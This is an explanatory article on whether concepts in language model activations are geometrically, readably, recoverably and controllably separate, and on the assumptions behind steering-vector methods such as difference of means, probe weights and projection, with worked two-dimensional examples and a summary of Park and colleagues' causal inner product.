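# Whether concepts in language model activations are separable or entangled, and what steering methods assume

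## What it means for two concepts to be separate inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, look for human concepts in those numbers, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, whether a review is positive, or whether a statement is true. They also want to steer the model, which means changing its output by adding to the numbers.

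Measuring a concept in a model's activations and steering the model toward it are both easiest if the concept is separate from others. For example, a measurement of politeness should not partly reflect formality, and steering toward politeness should not change formality. Researchers disagree about how far real models meet this ideal, partly because two concepts can be separate in one sense of the word and mixed in another.

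### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this first vector to a basic definition that ignores context. Apart from information about its position, the token "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about money as in one about a river. The vector then passes through a series of paired layers. The first in each pair, an attention layer, brings in information from earlier tokens, so "water", "mud" or "fish" can move the vector for "bank" toward the riverside meaning. The second, a multi-layer perceptron, is a small network of artificial neurons that processes each token's vector separately. After the last pair, the model turns the vector into a score for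 every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the token's first vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

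An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token, usually the residual stream at that point. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied two models with 32 layers and one with 48. A text of 100 tokens therefore gives 3,200 activations in each of the first two models and 4,800 in the third. They used the last token's activation from a layer a little under halfway through each model.

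A single coordinate in the residual stream has no built-in meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions rather than in individual coordinates.

### Concepts as directions

A direction in activation space specifies how much to add to or subtract from each number in an activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects the popularity of the idea that directions represent concepts with a 2013 finding about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman". If the same difference appears in many such pairs, it is natural to treat it as the direction of gender.

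A simple model extends this to many concepts at once. It describes an activation h as a sum:

h = c_1 a_1 + c_2 a_2 + … + c_m a_m

Here c_k is the value of concept k in the text, for example how formal the text is. The concept's representation vector, a_k, is the change in the activation h when c_k rises by one and everything else stays fixed.

The claim that concepts correspond to directions in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It does not hold for every concept. Lee and colleagues list exceptions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that the claim can be tested only once a researcher names the model, layer, concept and texts.

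Reading a concept means going the other way, from h back to c_k, and this takes another vector. The dot product of two vectors, written with a raised dot, is what one gets by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A probe vector b_i is a vector whose dot product with an activation gives the value of concept i. Putting the sum above into the dot product shows what a probe picks up:

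b_i · h = c_1 (b_i · a_1) + c_2 (b_i · a_2) + … + c_m (b_i · a_m)

The reading equals c_i for every text if b_i · a_i is 1 and b_i · a_j is 0 for every other concept j. When b_i · a_j is not 0, concept j also affects the reading of concept i. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call this interference in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. It is positive if concept j raises the reading and negative if concept j lowers it. They also split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that other work often treats as equivalent: that activations are a sum of this kind, and that a probe vector can recover each value.

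### Four senses of "separable"

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

With that, researchers can mean any of the following when they call two concepts separable:

- Reading: each concept has a probe vector that gives its value, whatever the value of the other concept.
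- Geometry: the two representation vectors are orthogonal.
- Recovery: the available data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one answer as to what the representation vectors are, up to harmless changes such as their order and scale. The technical word is "identifiable".
- Control: someone can change one concept in the model's output without changing the other.

Whether two concepts can be read separately, and whether they are geometrically separate, depends only on the activation vectors. Whether they can be recovered separately also depends on the evidence a researcher has. Whether they can be controlled separately depends on what the rest of the model does with an altered activation, which measurements at one layer cannot establish. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a concept is readable from an activation,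 but not that later layers use it.

Researchers often hope that one kind of separation will bring another. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) push features toward orthogonality because they want an intervention on one feature to leave the others unchanged. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask whether readable, well-separated features also give independent control, and they test separation and control individually. Even in the simplest case, two concepts in two dimensions, the concepts can be separate in one sense but not in another.

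### Formality and politeness in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and only two concepts affect it. Formality has the representation vector a_F = (1, 0) and politeness has a_P = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The angle between them is about 53 degrees, so the two concepts are entangled in the geometric sense.

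They are still perfectly readable. Take the probe vectors b_F = (1, −0.75) and b_P = (0, 1.25):

| | a_F = (1, 0) | a_P = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| b_F = (1, −0.75) | 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1 | 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 |
| b_P = (0, 1.25) | 0 × 1 + 1.25 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 |

Each probe gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other. A text with formality 2 and politeness 1 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The formality probe correctly gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and the politeness probe correctly gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

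Using a representation vector as a probe is a mistake. Projecting a_F onto a_P gives 0.6, so a text that is formal and not at all polite would get a politeness score of 0.6. The text with formality 2 and politeness 1 would score 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, more than twice its true politeness.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the same point with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Exact reading requires each probe vector to be orthogonal to the other concept's representation vector, but the representation vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues prove that, given enough dimensions and only a few active features per text, probes can read every feature to within a small error even when all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction.

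Formality has no effect on the second coordinate, but the formality probe b_F gives it a weight of −0.75 to cancel the effect of politeness. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem with two measurement channels, one that records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and one that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the signal comes from would wrongly conclude that it is present in both channels, and might operate in the wrong place.

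*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses hypothetical data to show how logistic regression, a common way to train a probe on a language model's activations, can learn a direction that tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from an overlapping feature. The learned direction can separate true statements from false ones well but still be a poor estimate of the direction in which truth moves activations.

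When concept directions overlap, probes that read each concept exactly are more sensitive to noise. Both probe vectors in the example have length 1.25, so random noise in the activations affects the readings 1.25 times as much as it would with orthogonal directions. At a cosine of 0.99, the probes would need a length of about 7. Garg and colleagues show that if all representation and probe vectors must have length 1, near-exact reading requires different concepts to have nearly orthogonal directions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, which is called superposition, no set of linear probes can cancel all the interference at once.

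Recovering the concepts is harder than reading them, because a_F and a_P may not be known. Given only the activation (2.6, 0.8), someone can describe it as 2 units of formality and 1 of politeness, or as 2.6 units of one concept along (1, 0) and 0.8 units of another along (0, 1). The same is true of every other activation in the example. The two descriptions fit equally well, but the concepts are orthogonal only in the second. Haufe and colleagues point out that splitting data into directions and values has no unique solution without further assumptions, and that different assumptions generally lead to different splits. If a researcher has labels for how formal and how polite each text is, and the two vary separately, the activations determine both vectors.

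Adding a_F to an activation raises the exact formality reading by 1 and leaves the exact politeness reading unchanged. Adding the probe vector b_F raises the formality reading by about 1.56 and lowers the politeness reading by about 0.94. So steering with a vector that measures formality perfectly would also make the text less polite. This matters in practice because steering methods often reuse a probe direction, as Sadeghi and Becker note.

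Concepts that are readable and correctly recovered may still not be separately controllable. Even adding a_F leaves politeness unaffected only if the later layers respond to politeness as b_P measures it. If a later layer responds to the projection onto a_P, adding a_F will raise that layer's input by 0.6, just as if the text had become more polite.

### Overlapping directions and overlapping texts

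The angle between a_F and a_P is one source of entanglement. Another is the texts that researchers use to estimate the directions. Polite texts tend to be formal, so a researcher who compares polite texts with other texts is partly comparing formal texts with informal ones.

Suppose a text's activation includes the vector a_P if the text is polite and a_F if it is formal. The difference of means estimates the politeness vector by taking the average activation on polite texts and subtracting the average on the rest. If formal texts are equally common in both groups, formality cancels out and the result is a_P. If 80% of the polite texts are formal and only 20% of the others are, the averages also differ by 0.6 a_F, so the result is a_P + 0.6 a_F.

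The table below combines this with the two possible geometries. The last column gives the amount of formality that the estimated vector contains.

| Directions | Texts | Estimated politeness vector | Cosine with a_F | Formality contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, a_P = (0, 1) | Balanced | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, a_P = (0, 1) | Co-occurring | (0.6, 1) | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Overlapping, a_P = (0.6, 0.8) | Balanced | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0 |
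| Overlapping, a_P = (0.6, 0.8) | Co-occurring | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.83 | 0.6 |

The cosine doesn't show whether similarity comes from overlap between the concepts or from a contaminated estimate. An estimate with a cosine of 0.60 can represent politeness accurately, while one with a lower cosine, 0.51, can contain a good deal of formality. Balanced texts fix a contaminated estimate but not overlap, which requires probe vectors that cancel it.

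In the extreme case, every polite text is formal and every formal text is polite. The activations then vary only along a_F + a_P = (1.6, 0.8), and they don't show how to divide that vector between the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues accept that no method can disentangle completely correlated concepts without assumptions, but add that, in theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts vary separately can be enough to separate them.

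The two sources may also be connected through the model's training. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in a controlled setting where they had to store which words occur in internet texts, using fewer dimensions than there were words. When words tended to occur together, the networks arranged their features to match, so that interference between active features was helpful and not just noise. If language models do the same, formality and politeness might overlap because they co-occur in the training texts. A researcher could then perfectly balance the texts used to estimate the two directions and still find an angle well below 90 degrees between them.

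## How steering vectors are made and what each method assumes

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a layer and replaces each activation h there with

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v sets the direction of the change, and the steering strength α sets its size. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The later layers process h' instead of h. The model's weights don't change, so steering takes much less compute than retraining.

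Methods differ in where they apply the steering vector and how they scale it. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition changes the activation at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition changes it at every position during generation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales v to length 1 and makes the push proportional to the length of each activation. The same value of α can therefore mean different things in different papers.

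### Vectors from contrasting prompts

Many methods start from pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example for short-sightedness, in which a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher records the model's activation at that letter in each copy. The copies are otherwise identical, so the difference between the two activations should reflect the choice. It also reflects the letters themselves, unless each letter stands for the impatient answer about equally often across questions.

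Activation Addition subtracts the activations of a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

This equals the difference of means, which is the average of all the h⁺ minus the average of all the h⁻. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is the single vector v that minimizes the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺ over the pairs. The proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. But if the two sets of activations differ in several concepts, adding this vector changes all of them.

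Another option is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers compute it either from the differences between pairs or from the activations themselves. Im and Li show that both versions can fail even on an ideal dataset, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector, but the differences have no first principal component because they don't vary. The first principal component of the activations follows whatever varies most across the texts, which may be their topic. So this method assumes that the target concept is the largest source of variation in the examples.

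A researcher can also train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as v. This assumes that a good direction for reading a concept is also good for changing it, which was not true of the formality probe. Im and Li add that training a classifier doesn't determine how long v should be. One common rule sets v's length to the standard deviation of the activations along v, which may be much smaller than the gap between the two sets.

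Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using the same layer for all and the best α for each. The difference of means gave the highest accuracy on all seven. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), it reached 90%, compared with 82% for classifier weights, 68% for the principal component of the differences, and 62% for the principal component of the activations.

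The ranking does not hold for every version of these methods. Xenos and colleagues tested a version that takes principal components only from examples of the target concept. On the newer model Qwen3-8B, this version beat the difference of means on benchmarks of open-ended concepts, personality traits and emotions.

Method names do not reliably identify the formulas used. Im and Li describe Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making models more truthful, as using classifier weights, while *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes it as using mean differences in individual attention heads. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) warns that researchers use "difference of means" loosely for several constructions.

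### Vectors from training, and removal by projection

Gradient descent can find a steering vector without contrasting prompts. The researcher collects prompts x with desired outputs y, starts from a random v, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss

L(v) = −log p(y | x, h + αv)

which is small when the steered model gives y a high probability. Braun describes early work by Subramani and colleagues (2022), who trained vectors that made the model GPT-2 reproduce target sentences almost perfectly. This method makes no assumption about which direction represents the concept. It assumes instead that only the concept makes the desired outputs more likely. If a vector that promotes a few common words lowers the loss just as well, training may find that vector.

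Steering vectors can come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features. The autoencoder has a vector for each feature, which it adds to the rebuilt activation when the feature is active. To steer, a researcher finds a feature that seems to match the concept and uses its vector as v. This method assumes that the match holds in new texts and that adding the vector raises this feature without changing others. Chalnev and colleagues (2024), whose method Braun also describes, relax the second assumption. They measured how adding various vectors changed all the features, fitted a linear map to the results, and used it to choose a vector that should raise the target feature and few others.

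Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept instead of adding it. For a direction u of length 1, projection does this by subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along u:

h' = h − (u · h) u

The size of the change now depends on the activation. The text from the earlier example, with formality 2 and politeness 1, has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Removing the formality direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). The exact politeness reading is still 1, but the exact formality reading is −0.6 instead of 0, because projection removed 2.6 units along (1, 0) and 0.6 of those came from politeness. Subtracting only the 2 units of formality would have left (0.6, 0.8), the activation of a text with politeness 1 and no formality. Projection therefore assumes that u is orthogonal to the directions of other concepts. It also assumes that a value of zero along u means the concept is absent. If neutral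 texts have a value of 3, projection moves them to 0, well past neutral.

### What a difference of means contains

The sum from the previous section, h = c_1 a_1 + … + c_m a_m, shows exactly what a difference of means picks up. Averaging over the prompts with the concept replaces each value c_j by its average over those prompts. The same happens for the prompts without the concept. Write D_j for the first average minus the second. Subtracting then gives, for target concept k,

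v = D_k a_k + Σ D_j a_j, where the sum runs over every other concept j

The vector is pure only if D_j is 0 for all the other concepts, except in special cases where their contributions cancel. So the central assumption of difference of means is that the two sets of prompts differ, on average, only in the target concept. The method does not require the directions a_j to be orthogonal.

Suppose the formal prompts are 1 unit more formal than the informal ones, but also 0.5 units more polite. With a_F = (1, 0) and a_P = (0.6, 0.8),

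v = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4)

Applying the exact probes to v confirms that it contains both concepts, with a formality reading of 1.3 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 1 and a politeness reading of 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Steering with α = 1 therefore adds half a unit of politeness, and α = 2 adds one unit. This error is easy to miss because the cosine between v and the true formality direction is 0.96.

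The researcher can correct the vector by adding blunt formal prompts and polite informal ones until average politeness is the same in both sets. D_P then becomes 0 and v becomes (1, 0). Adding more prompts of the original kind would only reduce random error, so the estimate would still converge to the wrong vector, (1.3, 0.4).

Real prompt pairs can differ in many ways at once. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one formality pair contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. The two prompts also differ in medium and reader, and probably in length. The same problem arises in image generation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age vector built from young women and old men, which changes gender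 along with age. The remedy there is also to balance the pairs.

Xenos and colleagues measured how much an unbalanced mix of topics weakens steering in an experiment on ten concepts. They used a variant of difference of means that compares the target concept with the average of all the concepts in the dataset. They built vectors from two sets of prompts of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single group of topics. The unbalanced set reduced the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 out of a maximum of 2, and its vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the over-represented topic.

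Removing the topic direction from v restored the score to 0.583. This fix requires knowing the direction, and it can overcorrect when directions overlap. For example, projecting politeness out of (1.3, 0.4) gives (0.64, −0.48), a shortened copy of the formality probe. Steering with it would lower politeness by 0.6.

Xenos and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the part of v along directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. The fix scored 0.543 on the lopsided prompts. It works because topic also varies among the other concepts' examples. An unwanted concept that varied mainly among the target concept's examples would probably remain in the vector.

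In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model missed every contradiction because it almost always answered "entailment" (the statement follows). They made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation on its failures from the average on its successes. Applying the vector only to contradictions raised accuracy to 100%. On questions that the model already answered well, the vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the steered model started calling valid conclusions contradictions. In the data used to make the vector, success on a contradiction nearly always coincided with the answer "contradiction", so the vector promoted that answer instead of improving the reasoning. A vector made from the first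 principal component similarly lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

### Assumptions about the rest of the model

A vector can represent the right concept in the training prompts and still fail to steer. Four further assumptions matter.

The derivation above assumes that the concept has the same direction in every context, since it uses one a_k for all texts. If formality moves activations in one direction in emails and another in dialogue, v is a weighted average of the two directions and may not steer well in either context.

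Steering assumes that later layers treat the shifted activation as they would a natural one. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that if v is random, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activation is zero. An exact match is a very strict standard, though, since even a tiny random shift would fail it.

Later layers respond more strongly to changes in v in some directions than in others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a model's response curves as v changes in different directions. Across 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer, the curvature was 50 to 3,727 times as great in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive. Typically, only 1–5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector lay along the 15 most sensitive directions, but removing that part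 improved steering of open-ended text in all 25 settings tested. Two vectors that point almost the same way can therefore have noticeably different effects.

A larger α must also give more of the concept and not something else. Finally, if a researcher steers several concepts at once, the effects of their vectors must add up. *VIAS* (2026), which concerns steering toward several values, notes that mixing the vectors for different values gives no new direction if they lie along the same axis.

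Researchers can test much of this before deployment, with varying confidence:

- They can check balance by scoring both sets of prompts for other concepts, but only for concepts they think to score.
- They can check for a common direction by computing differences separately in several contexts and comparing them.
- They can check the effect of α by trying a range of strengths on new prompts.
- They can check addition by trying the combinations they plan to use. The number of combinations grows quickly: ten vectors already make 45 pairs.

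Whether later layers treat an activation as natural is harder to test directly. Researchers can look for signs that they don't, such as less fluent text or worse performance on other tasks. Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing the vector on related questions that the model already answers correctly and that have the same answer options. Unrelated questions, such as trivia, would not have revealed the fault they found, because "contradiction" is not a possible answer.

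*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers a test for predicting steering success without steering the model. The test applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and counts how often the correct next token ranks first. Across 24 concepts and five models, the highest count at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation came from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, it was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher on three others. The test covers only single-token answers.

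Billa also found that high probe accuracy at a layer does not guarantee that steering will work there. In one model, an ordinary probe classified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

### Evidence on whether concepts keep the same direction

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a set of two-option questions for each. For each behavior, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions. They measured how much steering raised the model's score for the desired answer relative to the other answer. Steering raised this relative score on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

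They then looked for properties of the training activations that could predict these differences. One was agreement, the average cosine between v and each pair's difference. If a behavior has the same direction in every question, agreement should be high. The other was separation along the difference-of-means line, which runs through the averages of the two sets. They measured separation by projecting the activations onto this line and dividing the gap between the two averages by the spread within each set.

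Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviors with higher agreement or better separation. Braun, whose thesis extends the same work, reports that these rank correlations were statistically significant.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured success by how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer rose with α. Depending on the model, success had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with agreement and 0.69 to 0.82 with separation, though they measured separation across the whole activation space rather than along the difference-of-means line. These correlations are strong, but they leave about 33% to 60% of the variation in success unexplained. They remained fairly strong, at 0.65 to 0.74, after adjustment for differences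 between datasets or between layers.

It is less clear that low agreement means a concept lacks a common direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations from one fixed target direction plus randomly active features. Agreement tracked how well v matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Because the target direction never changed, low agreement in these data could come only from noise. In real models, it could come from noise or from the lack of a common direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that the best axis for steering does differ from one text to the next.

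Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a short v. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Because the experiments did not rescale the vectors, behaviors whose differences agreed less were also steered with shorter vectors. This could explain some of the smaller effects, but not why steering backfired more often, because shortening a vector does not reverse its direction.

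Braun also reports that classifiers could separate the two sets of activations with little overlap, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a usable direction exists and that the difference of means misses it, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labeling of that many activations.

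Making the differences agree more closely does not seem to make steering more reliable. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven styles of prompt, some of which opened with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior. These instructions made the differences agree much more closely, but no style clearly steered better than the others. With every style, steering backfired on 29% to 43% of questions. A likely reason is that all the positive prompts for a behavior shared one instruction, so the differences agreed partly because each included that instruction's effect.

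High agreement does not rule out contamination either. If every formal prompt is exactly 1 unit more formal and 0.5 units more polite than its partner, every difference is (1.3, 0.4), so agreement is perfect but v still adds politeness. Agreement and separation help identify vectors that will steer weakly or erratically, but they do not show which concept a vector changes.

Both sets of experiments used multiple-choice questions and differences of means, so the results may not carry over to free text or other methods. Other methods have also been unreliable, though. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of the models.

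### Methods and their assumptions

All the methods below assume that the concept has the same direction in every context and that later layers process the altered activation as they would a natural one. Methods that add a vector also assume that its effect grows with α, and combining vectors assumes that their effects add. The table lists each method's additional assumptions.

| Method | Further assumption | What happens if it is false | Check before deployment |
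|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | The two sets of prompts differ, on average, only in the target concept | v also changes the other concepts | Score both sets for other concepts |
| First principal component | The target concept varies more than anything else in the examples | v follows something else, such as topic | See whether v separates labeled examples |
| Probe weights | The best direction for reading the concept is also right for changing it | v changes concepts that the probe was canceling out | Steer and measure other concepts |
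| Gradient descent on outputs | Only the target concept makes the desired outputs more likely | v promotes particular words or answers | Try prompts and answers unlike those in training |
| SAE feature | The feature matches the concept, and its vector changes no other feature | v changes something narrower, broader or different | Test the feature on new texts and measure other features while steering |
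| Removal by projection | The direction is orthogonal to those of other concepts, and zero means the concept is absent | Projection removes too much or too little | Measure the target and other concepts before and after removal |

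## The view that concepts are separate directions

Most of the assumptions in that table would hold if every concept had its own direction and moving along that direction didn't change unrelated concepts. Supporters of the linear representation hypothesis think this is roughly true of many concepts. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions represent all the features a network uses, from a weak version, in which they represent some. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle, refute the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because a supporter can always answer that it doesn't cover the counterexample.

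Linear probes for a concept are sometimes inaccurate because researchers have described the concept in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the board was linearly readable.

The most developed form of the view appears in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which connects three ideas that others had used loosely: that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ by a common direction, that a linear probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector can change only that concept.

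### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, "king" and "queen" are a counterfactual pair because the words differ only in gender. They write this concept as male⇒female, with an arrow to give the direction a sign.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can take any value regardless of the other's value. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian don't, because a word can't change into French and into Russian at once. Possible combinations count even if they are rare, so formality and politeness would be causally separable even if almost every polite text were formal, because a writer can be polite and informal, or formal and rude.

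### Reading and steering at the last layer

The theory covers only the model's final step. Let h be the last layer's activation for the last token of a text x. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The score of y as the next token is h · γ(y), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(h · γ(y)) / Σ exp(h · γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′

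The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that the difference γ(female word) − γ(male word) points in the same direction, b_G, for every pair, though its length may vary. Then b_G is a probe vector for gender. The larger h · b_G is, the more probable the female word is relative to the male word in any pair. An ordinary probe might treat French as evidence of maleness if the French texts it was trained on were mostly about men. The vector b_G avoids this because it comes from pairs that differ only in gender.

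Adding a steering vector a_G to h changes the log-odds of each gender pair in proportion to a_G · b_G, and those of each English–French pair in proportion to a_G · b_L, where b_L is the probe vector for language. So a_G steers gender alone if a_G · b_G is positive and the dot product of a_G with the probe vector for every concept causally separable from gender, such as language, is 0. This is similar to the earlier condition for exact reading, but here the word pairs give the probe vectors and the steering vector is unknown.

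One way to find a_G directly is to use pairs of texts that change only what the model predicts about gender, but Park and colleagues point out that such texts are hard to find. Computing a_G from b_G would be much easier.

### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The simplest choice of steering vector is b_G itself. This works only if b_G is orthogonal to the probe vectors of all the other separable concepts, and that orthogonality depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

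Take two dimensions, with b_G = (1, 0), b_L = (0, 1) and an activation h = (2, 3). The readings are 2 for gender and 3 for language. Now replace every unembedding vector (p, q) with (p + q, q), and every activation (p, q) with (p, q − p). The second change undoes the first, so every dot product between an activation and an unembedding vector stays the same:

| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
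|---|---|---|
| Gender probe b_G | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Language probe b_L | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activation h | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Gender reading h · b_G | 2 | 2 |
| Language reading h · b_L | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of b_G and b_L | 0 | 0.71 |

The model gives every token the same probability as before, but the angle between the gender and language directions has changed from 90 degrees to 45. Any invertible linear change to the unembedding vectors preserves the probabilities, as long as a matching change to the activations undoes it. Training scores only the model's probabilities, so it does not favor one set of coordinates over another. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles between concepts to be meaningful.

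### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that, like the dot product, defines lengths and angles. Every inner product of x and y can be written as xᵀMy, the dot product of x with My, for a suitable matrix M. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the probe vectors of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal, so that b_GᵀMb_L = 0.

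Such an M turns probes into steering vectors. If a_G = Mb_G, then a_G · b_L is 0 by the definition, and a_G · b_G is positive because the inner product of a nonzero vector with itself is always positive. So a_G meets both conditions for steering gender alone.

Finding M from known concepts would take thousands of well-estimated directions, so Park and colleagues make an additional assumption. They assume that knowing a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French reveals almost nothing about whether it is male or female. More precisely, a_G · γ(y) and a_L · γ(y) are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Each token counts once, however often it appears in text, so the assumption allows gender and language to be correlated in actual writing.

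If there are also as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, these conditions fix M except for one positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing those numbers and set them all to 1. The result is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which measures how much each pair of coordinates varies together across the vocabulary. Using its inverse amounts to whitening the space, or rescaling it so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions.

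Suppose the old coordinates in the example were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1. In the new coordinates, Cov(γ) has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying b_L = (1, 1) by this inverse gives (0, 1), which restores the right angle with b_G = (1, 0). The steering vector for gender is a_G = (1, −1). Adding it to an activation raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged (1 − 1 = 0), whereas adding b_G would raise both by 1.

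### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts: 22 relations between words (such as singular⇒plural and male⇒female), four pairs of languages, and common⇒rare. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

They first checked whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. For each pair, they estimated the direction from the other pairs, then measured how far the left-out pair's difference lay along it. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For every concept except thing⇒part (for example, "bus" and "seats"), the counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction much better than the random pairs did.

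They computed the estimated causal inner product for every pair of concepts. Most values were close to 0, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with one another, and lower⇒upper case overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns and English only proper ones. The ordinary dot product also did fairly well on LLaMA-2, but it gave common⇒rare a large overlap with many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, the dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still did.

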